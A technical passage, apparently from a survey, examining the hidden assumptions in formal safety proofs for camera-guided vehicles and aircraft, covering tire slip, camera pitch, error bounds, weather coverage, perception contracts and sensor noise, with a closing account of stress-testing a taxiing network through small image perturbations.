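Some of the omitted effects barely change the stopping distance. At full braking, the modeled car slows at 7.93 m/s² and stops from 20 m/s in 25.2 m. A 5% downhill slope reduces the deceleration by 0.49 m/s² and adds 1.7 m to the stop. A 10 m/s tailwind reduces the deceleration from air drag on a typical car by less than 0.1 m/s², which adds about 0.2 m.

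The constant a₀ is a bigger worry because it slows the car at about a quarter of gravitational acceleration with the brakes off. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their work on surrogates without latent variables, uses 0.3 to 0.55 m/s² for its own braking car. If a₀ were 0.42 m/s² and a₁ stayed the same, the stop from 20 m/s would take 34.4 m instead of 25.2 m. The total deceleration, a₀ + a₁ = 7.93 m/s², is reasonable for a dry road, so the model is less suspect when the controller brakes hard. When the controller brakes late or lightly, the modeled car may slow more than a real one would.

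### The price of another variable

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes it hard to put the missing ones back. A third variable split into 128 parts would increase the taxiing grid from 16,384 cells to 2,097,152. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) gives a fuller model of a car, with four separate wheels and a body that pitches and rolls. Splitting each of its 14 state variables into 128 parts would give 128¹⁴ cells, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

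Modeling tire slip alone adds two variables, the vehicle's sideways speed and its rate of turn. *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a slow car with four variables and a fast one, whose tires slip considerably, with six. On a grid that divides each variable's range into 128 parts, the two extra variables multiply the number of cells by 16,384.

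Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 GPU-hours for the 10,000 cells of the gray braking grid. Splitting a third variable into 100 parts would raise this to about 104,000 GPU-hours, or 12 years on one GPU, if the average time per cell stayed the same. Cai and colleagues list systems with more state variables among the problems that will require better methods.

### When tire slip is harmless

The taxiing equations are a form of the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the left and right wheels into one and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. A real tire has to slip a little to produce any cornering force, so the assumption is good as long as the turn needs little force. The sideways acceleration in a turn is v² tan φ / L, which for the aircraft 10 m off center gives

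5² × tan 7.4° / 5 ≈ 0.65 m/s²

Adding the largest heading error in the initial set, 10° away from the centerline, raises the lateral acceleration to about 1.0 m/s². At 20 m/s, the same 7.4° of steering would require 10.4 m/s², slightly more than Bou Ghosn and colleagues recorded when driving an Audi near its grip limit on a test track.

*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) treats the kinematic bicycle model as valid while the sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road. The limit comes from a comparison with a more detailed simulated car on curves of constant radius. In the kinematic model, the steering angle for a given radius is the same at every speed. Above a certain speed, the detailed car needs a different angle, so the kinematic model mispredicts the car's path. *GM3*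 (2025), a physical model for small vehicles, repeats this limit and cites an experiment in which the heading error grew as the curve got sharper, because the car turned less than its wheels pointed.

On dry pavement, with μ close to 1, the limit is 4.9 m/s², more than seven times what the 7.4° taxiing turn needs at 5 m/s. The shortcut is then harmless, at least if an aircraft on three wheels behaves roughly like a car. At the same steering angle, the aircraft would reach the limit at 13.7 m/s. On ice, with μ around 0.1, the limit falls to 0.49 m/s² and the taxiing turn exceeds it. So even at 5 m/s, the two equations require that the runway not be icy, a condition missing from the theorem.

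Polack and colleagues also built the limit into a motion planner, which caps the steering angle at each speed to keep the planned path where the model is valid. This is a good way to turn a hidden assumption into a condition that software enforces. But their cap is a soft constraint, which the planner can exceed for a penalty, so a proof could not rely on it. The planner also needs a value for μ, which changes with the weather.

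A validity limit is also a weak premise for a proof because it doesn't give the size of the model's error within the limit. Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite earlier authors who put the limit for a more detailed model, which includes tire slip, at 0.4g or even 0.2g. The more detailed model is unlikely to fail sooner, so the authors probably disagreed about how much error is acceptable.

Bou Ghosn and colleagues measured the prediction errors of four models, all of which allow the tires to slip, over about 45 minutes of driving in a real Audi A6. The simplest, the linear tire model, makes the force proportional to the slip. The Dugoff and Pacejka models let the force level off, as a real tire's does. Pacejka's follows the real curve more closely but needs more fitted constants. The table gives the average error in predicted speed after one step of 0.02 s, for drives whose sideways acceleration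 stayed below 0.5g and for drives that exceeded it.

| Model | Forward speed (m/s) | Sideways speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, linear tires | 0.059, then 0.096 | 0.020, then 0.038 |
| Bicycle, Dugoff tires | 0.040, then 0.061 | 0.014, then 0.024 |
| Bicycle, Pacejka tires | 0.026, then 0.034 | 0.013, then 0.019 |
| Four wheels, Pacejka tires | 0.035, then 0.041 | 0.012, then 0.018 |

All four models get worse above 0.5g, so putting slip back does not remove the need for an error bound. Going from two wheels to four barely reduced the errors, but replacing the bicycle model's linear tires with Pacejka's curve cut its speed errors by 35 to 65%. A tire curve makes the formula for f more complicated but adds no state variables and therefore no grid cells. The added complexity may be acceptable, since Geng and colleagues attribute on average 78% of the excess width of their braking car's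 reachable sets to the camera surrogate and controller and the rest to the dynamics, though their dynamics were very simple.

### How pitch changes the picture

A model that omits tire slip gets the vehicle's position slightly wrong. Omitting pitch can be a more serious error, because the camera tilts with the vehicle body and every object in the image moves up or down.

A single camera can estimate the distance to an object on flat ground from how far below the horizon the object touches the road. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) gives the formula Z = fY/y, where Z is the distance, Y is the camera's height, f is its focal length (not the dynamics model), and y is how far the contact point lies below the center of the image. Equivalently, the distance is the camera's height divided by the tangent of the contact point's angle below the horizon.

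Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a stationary car is 30 m ahead. The car then touches the road 2.86° below the horizon. If braking tips the camera 1° nose-down, the contact point appears only 1.86° below the center of the image, and an estimator that assumes a level camera computes

1.5 m / tan 1.86° ≈ 46 m

The error grows sharply with distance. The same 1° of pitch makes a car 10 m away appear to be 11.3 m away, and a car 60 m away appear to be 199 m away.

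This error is dangerous because it makes the controller brake too gently. At 20 m/s, a controller that chooses a constant deceleration to stop 2 m short of a car 30 m away needs 7.1 m/s². If it reads the distance as 46 m, it commands only 4.5 m/s². The car then brakes less, its nose rises, the reading drops, and the controller brakes harder again. A state with only distance and speed cannot represent this cycle, because the same distance and speed can occur with different pitch angles and therefore different images.

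Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether a learned estimator behaves like the formula, using MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a road scene. They pasted cars into photographs and varied their size and vertical position separately. The network's estimates still reflected the change in distance when only the position varied, but did not change when only the size varied. The network evidently relied on vertical position, the cue that pitch disturbs.

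They then checked whether the network compensates for pitch by measuring how far the horizon implied by its distance estimates moves when the true horizon shifts. The slope of this relationship would be 1 with full compensation and 0 if the network assumed a fixed camera. It was 0.60 in ordinary driving images and 0.71 in images cropped at different heights to imitate 2 to 3° of pitch. In the cropped images, the estimated distances of obstacles shifted too. If the network corrects obstacle distances by the same 60 to 71%, 1° of nose-down pitch would make the car at 30 m read as 33 to 35 m, rather than 46 m without correction. The remaining error of 3 to 5 m is still large for a controller that aims to stop 1 to 3 m short.

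MonoDepth is an old network, and the braking benchmark uses a different one. The benchmark's images are also so small that, if 32 pixels span 45°, 1° of pitch moves the picture by only 0.7 pixels, and its network may rely on other cues. But newer systems still depend on the camera's position. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *CHARM3R* that detectors trained at one camera height misjudge distances at another. Detectors that learn distance directly and those that compute it from the ground plane err in opposite directions, and averaging the two estimates improved performance at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%. A heavy load lowers a car's camera, so height is another variable that a two-variable state leaves out.

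Engineers can make the controller less sensitive to pitch. *Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data-Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) artificially tilts the camera in the training images. *MoGDE* (2023) estimates pitch and roll from the vanishing point and the ground plane, then uses them to correct the distance estimate. But a proof about the improved controller still needs a surrogate that can generate tilted images.

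The simplest way to account for pitch in the proof would be to treat it as a latent variable with a physical range, say −1° to 1°, as Akinwande and colleagues do with the sun's altitude. The proof would then allow any pitch in that range at every step. This is conservative, since it covers every way the suspension could move within the range, and it adds no dimension to the grid. However, their surrogate would have to be redesigned, because pitch moves objects in the image and their latent variable cannot. The proof would also be harder, because at 30 m the formula's reading could be anything from 22 to 46 m.

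### Allowing for a bounded error

The standard fix for effects that act on the vehicle's motion is to let the disturbance w take any value up to size ε at each step, instead of setting it to zero. The program then enlarges the reachable set by ε at each step, and the simplification is conservative if the dynamics model's error never exceeds ε.

A short calculation shows how much this can cost. Compare a run of the real vehicle with a run of the undisturbed model from the same starting state. Suppose that one turn of the loop multiplies any existing difference between two runs by at most λ. After one step the runs differ by at most ε. After two steps the old difference has become λε and the model has erred by another ε, so the total is at most ε + λε. After T steps the bound is

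ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹) = ε(λᵀ − 1)/(λ − 1)

or simply εT if λ = 1. Take ε = 1 cm and the 320 steps of the taxiing benchmark. An error of 1 cm per 0.05 s step amounts to a sideways drift of 20 cm/s, which at 5 m/s means moving about 2.3° away from where the nose points.

| Stretching factor λ | Largest difference after 320 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 m |
| 1 | 3.2 m |
| 1.01 | 23 m |

The runway edge is 10 m from the centerline, so a 1 cm error is tolerable if λ is 1% below 1 but makes the proof fail if λ is 1% above 1. When λ is below 1, the loop corrects old errors as fast as new ones arrive, so the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − λ), here 1 m, however long the run lasts.

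For the taxiing aircraft, λ should be below 1. With small deviations, exact position estimates and a steering update once a second, the equations above imply that differences between two runs shrink by about 1.3% per step in the long run, so λ is about 0.987. This figure is calculated from the equations, not taken from a published source. In the short run, a difference in heading first grows into a difference in position, so ε and λ have to refer to a suitably weighted combination of the two. The network is a bigger source of uncertainty, because wherever its estimate jumps between similar images, two nearly identical runs can receive quite different steering commands, and λ for that step may be well above 1.

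A reachability program doesn't need a single λ for all states, because it tracks how the set actually spreads at each step. On a grid, however, a disturbance may enlarge the computed set by more than the formula predicts, because a 1 cm disturbance that carries a state across a cell border can add a whole cell, which is 17 cm wide in the taxiing grid.

A disturbance of this kind also cannot sensibly account for the pitch error. A distance reading that is 16 m too long could change the brake command by a large part of its range, and full braking reduces speed by only 5.40 × 0.05 = 0.27 m/s per step. If w had to cover that change, it could cancel most of the braking in the model.

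### Estimating the bound from recorded runs

The repair depends on the number ε, which has to be justified. A model is conformant when, with its disturbance included, it can reproduce everything the real system does. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) apply this idea to the taxiing controller in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. In each grid cell, they replace the network with a linear formula and add an uncertainty as large as the biggest gap between the two. A verification tool can in principle check that gap for every input. But the system they compare the model against is still the image generator joined to the controller, so the method doesn't show whether the model matches how an actual aircraft moves.

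For a vehicle, engineers have to compare the model with logs of the vehicle's state and commands from real drives, a procedure called conformance testing. For each logged step, they set the model to the measured state, apply the recorded command, and subtract the model's prediction from the next measured state. Resetting the model at every step keeps earlier errors from accumulating, so each difference comes from a single step. The largest difference is the estimate of ε.

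Bou Ghosn and colleagues produced their table of errors in this way from 132,000 samples. They reported averages because they wanted to compare models, but a proof needs the maximum error, which can be much larger. For the bicycle model with linear tires below 0.5g, the average forward speed error was 0.059 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.096 m/s, so some errors must have been several times the average.

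Even average errors can add up quickly. The best model in the table has an average forward speed error of 0.026 m/s per step below 0.5g. At 50 steps per second, the predicted speed would be off by 1.3 m/s after one second if every error had the same sign and nothing corrected them. Real errors probably largely cancel, and part of them may be measurement noise, but the theorem covers every sequence of disturbances, including those in which errors never cancel. Comparing the model with the vehicle over one-second intervals instead of single steps would give a tighter bound, although the proof would then need a separate margin for the moments in between.

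The largest recorded error is also only an estimate. If 132,000 independent samples contain no error above some value, then with 95% confidence the chance of exceeding that value on any one step is at most about 3/132,000, or 0.0023%. Over 320 steps, this adds up to about 0.7%. Successive samples from one drive are far from independent, so the actual guarantee is weaker. This is one reason to put statistical bounds on whole trajectories, as discussed later. The estimate also assumes that future drives resemble the recorded ones, so an ε measured on dry asphalt with new tires applies only to those conditions.

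### Unknown constants as part of the state

Some errors have a known cause, such as uncertainty about how well the brakes work. A general-purpose ε allows for too much here, because it also lets the brakes be strong at one step and weak at the next. Geng and colleagues instead add two constants to the state of their braking car. The brake gain, from 8 to 10 m/s², is the deceleration that full braking contributes, and the base deceleration, from 0.3 to 0.55 m/s², is the deceleration without braking. These ranges allow for differences in road friction and brake wear, but neither value changes during a run. A proof for every starting state therefore covers every combination of these values, and so a range of cars.

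The surrogate still needs only distance and speed as inputs, because brake wear isn't visible in an image of the road, but the reachability computation now has four dimensions. Geng and colleagues considered starting distances of 6 to 8 m, speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s and a horizon of 2 seconds. The car had to avoid a collision and end up no more than 3.5 m from the stationary car. Their program splits cells only where that seems useful, which takes less computation than a full four-dimensional grid. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 55.55% of the initial set was still undecided. The best of the other splitting rules left 60.96%, and splitting every dimension uniformly left 87%. The two added constants accounted for 53% of the program's splits. The extra variables therefore add a lot of computation, but 800 seconds is a short run, and the problem may still be solvable with more time.

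The chosen ranges are also narrow. The theorem assumes a brake gain of at least 8 m/s², which suits a dry road but excludes the wet road in the earlier example, where the brakes delivered only 5 m/s². It also excludes a 5% downhill slope, which would reduce a base deceleration of 0.42 m/s² to slightly below zero. A car that drives from dry asphalt onto a wet patch violates the assumption that the gain stays constant, even if both values are within the range. Letting the gain vary at every step would cover this case without adding a dimension, but the proof would then have to allow for brakes that change strength ten times a second.

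## One weather, one time of day, one stretch of runway

A wet patch on the road affects the camera image as well as braking. Reflections appear, lane markings fade, and the controller may estimate a different distance from the same position. All of this enters the equation for one turn of the loop through e, the environment. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) counts every factor outside the robot as part of the environment, including the place, road markings, weather and time of day.

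### Four claims about the environment

People shorten at least four different claims to "safe in varying conditions":

| Claim | The vehicle is safe... |
|---|---|
| Single | in one environment |
| List | in each of finitely many environments, constant during the run |
| Range | in every environment of a continuous set E, constant during the run |
| Changing | for every sequence of environments e₀, e₁, … from E |

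Each claim implies the ones above it in the table, provided its set includes their environments. The reverse does not hold.

Suppose a car's controller brakes correctly except when the sun is between 12° and 14° above the horizon, where glare hides the stationary car ahead. An engineer proves the car safe at every 10° of sun altitude from 0° to 90°. All ten proofs are correct, but at 13° the car still hits the stationary car. Near the equator, where the sun can climb 15° an hour, the dangerous window lasts about eight minutes each morning and again each evening. Checking every whole degree would reveal this failure, but could miss one confined to a window half a degree wide.

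To extend the proofs from the listed sun altitudes to the whole range, the engineer needs a limit on how much the controller's distance estimate can change between neighboring entries. If the estimate shifts by at most 0.2 m per degree of sun altitude, ten proofs that each allow for a 1 m error cover the whole range, because no altitude is more than 5° from an entry. Glare makes the estimate jump, so there is no useful limit in that case.

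It is also tempting to think that a vehicle that is safe in sunshine and safe in shade must be safe on a road with patches of both. Here is a made-up counterexample. The state is a pair of numbers (p, q), each between −1 and 1 at the start, and the system is unsafe if either exceeds 10. In sun, one turn of the loop changes (p, q) to (2q, 0). In shade, it changes (p, q) to (0, 2p). In constant sun, the state (1, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 0), and stays there. Constant shade is just as harmless. But if sun and shade alternate, the state goes

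(1, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16)

and is unsafe after four steps. In either environment the loop doubles one error and wipes out the other, and a switch at the wrong moment saves the doubled error from being wiped out. No real vehicle has these equations, but a real one does drive under bridges and past trees.

Some recent proofs do allow conditions to change during a run, including the sun-altitude proof of Akinwande and colleagues. Ma and colleagues also define their reachable set so that the environment can differ at every step. But the training data can still leave gaps between the conditions it samples. Akinwande and colleagues trained their color surrogate on 150 runs in one simulated town, each with its own sun altitude, an average of 0.6° apart. The surrogate interpolates between those altitudes. A narrow glare window could fall between two training runs, just as it fell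 between two proofs, and the theorem would then not account for the glare even though it covers the whole range of altitudes.

### Two hundred meters of runway

The taxiing proof of Katz and colleagues allows the latent variables, which mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, to take new values at every step. It keeps weather, time of day and runway fixed at one setting each. All the training images come from X-Plane's simulation of a 200 m stretch of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, starting about 300 m from the runway's end.

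The aircraft crosses that 200 m stretch in 40 seconds at 5 m/s, but the proof uses an invariant set, so it has no time limit. The theorem is therefore about an endless runway that looks like those 200 m everywhere.

Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Using a single environment only limits the scope of their result, as long as people who quote the result also state the place and the weather. But *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists low visibility, night, rain and crosswind among the situations that an autonomous taxiing function must handle without a pilot.

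### What happened when the conditions varied

A year before that proof, Fremont and colleagues tested how much the conditions matter, using Boeing's larger TaxiNet. Boeing did not say which images the network was trained on, so the testers could not target known gaps in the training data. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by running a simulator under many conditions. Each test had six parameters: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types, and the amount of rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centerline and angled up to 30° away from it. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centerline and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

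In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. To find the cause, the team reran the failed cases with the true positions in place of the network's position estimates. All of them passed, so every failure came from the network's estimates and not from the steering law.

The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. At 2 pm it performed worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, even though the runway was easy to see. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When the team switched off shadows in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared. A tire mark on the runway had so little effect that the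 team dropped it from the study.

They then trained new versions on the same number of images, taken under varied conditions:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

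Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the problems at the crossing were harder to fix. The version trained with extra images of the crossing rarely left the runway there but still strayed several meters, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding crossing images to an existing training set, instead of building a new one, lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

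These results suggest that the taxiing proof's single environment leaves out a lot, though they don't contradict the proof, which concerns a smaller network and milder starting angles. More testing of this kind would not fill the gap. Ten values for each of the five numerical parameters, combined with six cloud types, give 600,000 combinations, and safe runs for all of them would still support only a list claim.

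TaxiNet is old by now, but newer work has found similar failures in rain and fog. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the CARLA simulator to study a car that keeps its lane and follows another car. Their perception software combines two established networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, with a depth camera. They tried three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather, from heavy fog and rain to a clear sky. All nine runs under a clear sky were safe, but in all 45 runs in other weather the car crashed or left its lane. When true positions replaced the perception software's estimates, all 54 runs were safe, so perception errors again caused the failures. The team chose the five kinds of bad weather for being extreme, so these results don't give a failure rate for ordinary rainy days.

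### Perception contracts

A proof that has to cover every light level and sun angle will often fail, since some of them really are dangerous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, therefore search for the part of the range in which a proof succeeds. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who reviewed 104 papers for their assumptions.)

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It contains no images, so the proof needs no camera surrogate. The contract has to meet two conditions for a set of environments E:

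- Conformance: in every state x and every environment in E, the estimate that the perception software computes lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle meets its safety requirement as long as every estimate lies in M(x).

If both conditions hold, the contract is a conservative simplification, and the actual loop is safe in every environment in E. Larger sets M(x) make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. A contract that permits any estimate is trivial to conform to but useless for a proof.

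Li and colleagues define safety for an environment that stays constant during a run, but their proof also covers environments that change from step to step within E. This is because the proof allows any estimate in M(x) at each step, whichever environment in E produced it.

Earlier work on perception contracts fixed the set E in advance. Li and colleagues start from a wide range and a nominal environment in which the vehicle can meet its requirement from at least one starting state. Their algorithm then repeats three steps:

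1. Sample random states and environments, run the perception software on each, and fit a contract to the results. One regression gives the center of M(x), and a second gives a radius that takes in a chosen share of the samples.
2. Compute the reachable set, using the contract in place of the camera and the perception software.
3. Compare this set with the safety requirement. If the set always stays inside, the proof has succeeded for the current E. If at some moment the set lies entirely outside, return those starting states and environments as a counterexample. If it is partly outside, split the starting states in two, remove from E the environments in which the estimates are furthest off, and go back to step 1.

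Under some assumptions, the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample. One is that the contract approaches the software's actual estimates as E shrinks toward the nominal environment.

### The landing case

The main test case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The planned approach begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°. The state has six variables: three for position, two for the direction of the nose, and speed. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and direction. To meet the safety requirement, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes around the approach path that get smaller toward the runway. If it leaves them, it has to abort the landing.

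Two numbers describe the environment. Ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, with 1.0 as the nominal value. A spotlight represents the sun, and its angle relative to the runway ranges from about −6° to 34°, with 0° as the nominal value.

For starting positions in a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, the search succeeded after 12 rounds of refinement. It had removed many of the environments with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a region near the nominal brightness, at 0.95 to 1.1, for sun angles between 14° and 23°, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but in dim ambient light (0.4 to 0.6), the software worked reliably because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who varied only the brightness, with the sun at its nominal angle, would have found neither region.

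Simulated landings agreed with the map. All 30 landings in the remaining environments met the requirement, while eight of ten in the removed environments violated it. For a larger box of starting positions, 30 m long and 40 m high, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

The results were similar for a racing drone with 12 state variables, in an environment that varied in fog and light. After 23 refinements, the provable set had shrunk to a region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 test flights inside that region were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

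### What sampling leaves unproven

The correctness half of a contract is a proof. The conformance half is an estimate from samples, and in the landing case Li and colleagues aimed for 90% conformance rather than 100%. To be 99.9% confident that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one, they need

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

samples. They used 40,000 and measured 92.4%. (Strictly, this formula applies to a contract chosen before anyone draws the samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples the difference is probably small.)

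The theorem, however, requires every estimate in a run to lie inside the contract. Of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 successful landings, 29,590 did. That is 98.6%, better than the target, but it leaves 410 outside, or about 14 per landing, and the theorem doesn't cover a landing with even one. Only one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set and none violated the requirement, so the controller evidently tolerates some bad estimates. But this is a test result, and 30 successes in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%.

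The theorem would cover 99% of landings with 1,000 estimates each if at most one estimate in 100,000 fell outside the contract. Establishing this with the same 99.9% confidence would take about 690,000 fresh samples without a single violation. A simulator could supply that many. It would be harder to preserve the correctness proof, which might fail once the contract is wide enough to include the worst estimates.

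Like the average image errors discussed earlier, average conformance can hide the worst cases. Software could violate the contract in every state for 5% of the environments and still reach 95% conformance. Li and colleagues partly address this by showing conformance separately for each small patch of the environment range, but each patch contains infinitely many environments, and only finitely many are sampled.

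The percentages also assume that operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that no perception-contract method gives a guarantee once this distribution changes. Their alternative records a range of probabilities for each size of estimation error and computes a lower limit on the chance of a safe run. For a new environment, they collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges.

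The team tested this on a simple simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. In four repetitions of the original environment, the calculated probability was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant bias in the position estimates, it was zero. This was an easy test, because even the smallest of the ten biases made the agent fail about half its runs. The team left out milder biases that it couldn't classify with confidence. The reported probability is a median over all states, so it can be high even when the old ranges fit badly in almost half of them.

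Miao and colleagues use contracts while the vehicle is driving. They invert the contract to compute the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. With this method, 33 of the 45 runs that had failed in rain and fog succeeded, taking only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was at times outside the computed set. On test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so conformance is again the weak point.

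Whether a failed run became safe also depended on the steering controller. In the same weather and on the same roads, all 15 failed runs became safe with one controller, but only six of 15 did with another. A list of safe environments therefore applies only to the complete control loop it was computed for, and an engineer who replaces the steering controller has to compute it again.

### Can a list of conditions ever be complete?

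Each of these methods starts from a list of factors that somebody wrote down. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their work relies on experts to name the factors that matter most. Critics can fairly object that no such list is complete. Snow, roadworks, a dirty lens and a new advertising board all change the image, and there may always be another factor that nobody has thought of.

The TaxiNet study weakens this objection a little. Shadows were not among its six parameters, but time of day and clouds were. X-Plane computes shadows from those two, so the testers still found the problem. A short list of parameters can therefore expose causes that are not on it, but only if the simulator models how the listed parameters affect them.

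The usual reply to the objection is to state the operational design domain and claim nothing beyond it. A theorem for "this runway, dry, no cloud, between 10 am and noon" is narrow, but a dispatcher can check those conditions before the aircraft moves. Engineers can start from a standard vocabulary, such as the British Standards Institution's 2020 taxonomy for automated driving, or derive the conditions from data, the subject of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Regulators also use operational design domains, as a later section describes.

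The term "operational design domain" has a second meaning that can make a safety claim true by definition. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines the domain as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger safety. Every system is safe within a domain defined this way, and the hard part is finding the boundary. The paper's trained monitors predict, from a series of observations, when a system is about to cross it. If the domain is instead a list of conditions the manufacturer has published, "safe within its domain" can be false and therefore needs proof. The landing study connects the two meanings because its algorithm searches for a boundary that a manufacturer could then publish.

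Publishing the boundary in usable form takes more work. A sun angle is easy to look up, but "ambient light between 0.6 and 1.15" is in a simulator's units, and someone has to convert it to a light-meter reading. The boundary also has a hole in it, so the monitor has to check brightness and sun angle together, not just each against its own range.

The reply works only for the listed conditions. The model holds every other factor fixed without anyone having said so. If a crew repaints the runway overnight and the next morning is dry and cloudless, the dispatcher will find every listed condition satisfied. The theorem would need another condition, that the markings look as they did when the images were collected, and an engineer would have to think of it beforehand.

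## Treating the camera and other sensors as noiseless

Camera noise makes any two photographs that a camera takes of the same runway slightly different, even from the same spot and in the same light. Most of the proofs described so far have no term for this noise. In these proofs, the surrogate produces exactly one image for each combination of state and latent values, and the controller receives that image unaltered. In the world model of Akinwande and colleagues, for example, only the sun's altitude can change the image of a given state.

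### Six kinds of sensor error

People use "sensor noise" for errors that behave very differently in a closed loop.

| Error | What happens | Does a proof without a noise term cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | Every pixel varies a little, afresh in each image | No |
| Blur | Motion or vibration smears the edges | No |
| Exposure error | The whole image is too dark or too bright | Only if the controller corrects for it |
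| Lasting miscalibration | The camera has shifted in its mount, so every image is off in the same way | No |
| Dropped frame | No new image arrives | No |
| Error in the inferred position | The network misreads a perfectly good image | Yes, for images the surrogate can produce |

The last row is the exception because the network is part of the loop, so the proof includes the network's mistakes. Katz and colleagues found that the taxiing network's position estimates scattered around the true values by similar amounts on X-Plane images and on generated ones.

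Exposure is a partial exception, because the taxiing controller's brightness shift, described earlier, cancels any error that adds the same amount to each pixel. But a longer exposure multiplies brightness, so it also increases the contrast between white paint and gray asphalt, and the shift does not undo that. The braking surrogate of Cai and colleagues takes the distance as input but not the speed, so it cannot make the picture blurrier when the car goes faster.

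A small but lasting sensor error can keep the aircraft off center. Suppose the camera has twisted by 1°, so the network reads every heading 1° wrong. (A real twist would probably disturb the position estimate too.) The steering law φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ then gives zero steering when the aircraft is 0.44/0.74 ≈ 0.59 m off center, so the aircraft settles there. A twist of 2.5° would leave it about 1.5 m off center, the most that Boeing's requirement allowed.

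### A speedometer without error

The braking benchmark also gives the controller the car's exact speed, whereas real cars usually measure speed from wheel rotation. Under hard braking the tires slip and the wheels turn more slowly than the car moves, so the reading is too low. The simple controller from the pitch example keeps choosing the constant deceleration that would stop the car 2 m short of the obstacle. Suppose the car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the reading is 5% low throughout, the controller brakes too gently at first, but feedback lets it compensate later, and the car stops about 1.6 m short. If the reading is 15% low, the controller reaches full braking too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The benchmark's controller is a neural network, so its tolerance for speed errors may be quite different.

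This idealization looks easy to fix. The proof could give the controller v + n instead of v, with n ranging over, say, ±1 m/s. This would add one input to the joined network without adding a dimension to the grid, but the wider range of braking commands would leave some cells undecided. Geng and colleagues avoid the issue because their braking controller uses only the image.

### How small image changes steered an aircraft off the taxiway

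In 2020, a year before the taxiing proof, Julian and colleagues measured how much image disturbance the taxiing network tolerates. Their method, adaptive stress testing, treats the simulator as a black box and trains a search program to make the aircraft fail by altering each image before the controller receives it. The program receives a small penalty for each alteration, which grows with its size, and a very large penalty if the run ends with the aircraft still within 10 m of the centerline. It therefore searches for the most likely failure, assuming that small alterations are more likely than large ones.

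Searching over all 128 pixels at every step would have taken far too long. The team instead let the program choose a single number δ, the most by which any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1, and a direction, left or right. A verification tool called Marabou then computed the alteration within that limit that moves the rudder command furthest in the chosen direction. These are the results when the program could choose only the direction and always used the full limit:

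| Largest change per pixel | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | Never more than 5 m off center |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Off the taxiway after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Off the taxiway after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Off the taxiway after 11 images |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 gray levels in an ordinary image file. At 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough to take it off the taxiway. At 0.035 it wasn't, and the program instead turned the aircraft right first, then sharply left and off the taxiway. When the program could also use weaker alterations, it swung the aircraft back and forth across the centerline until it left the taxiway.

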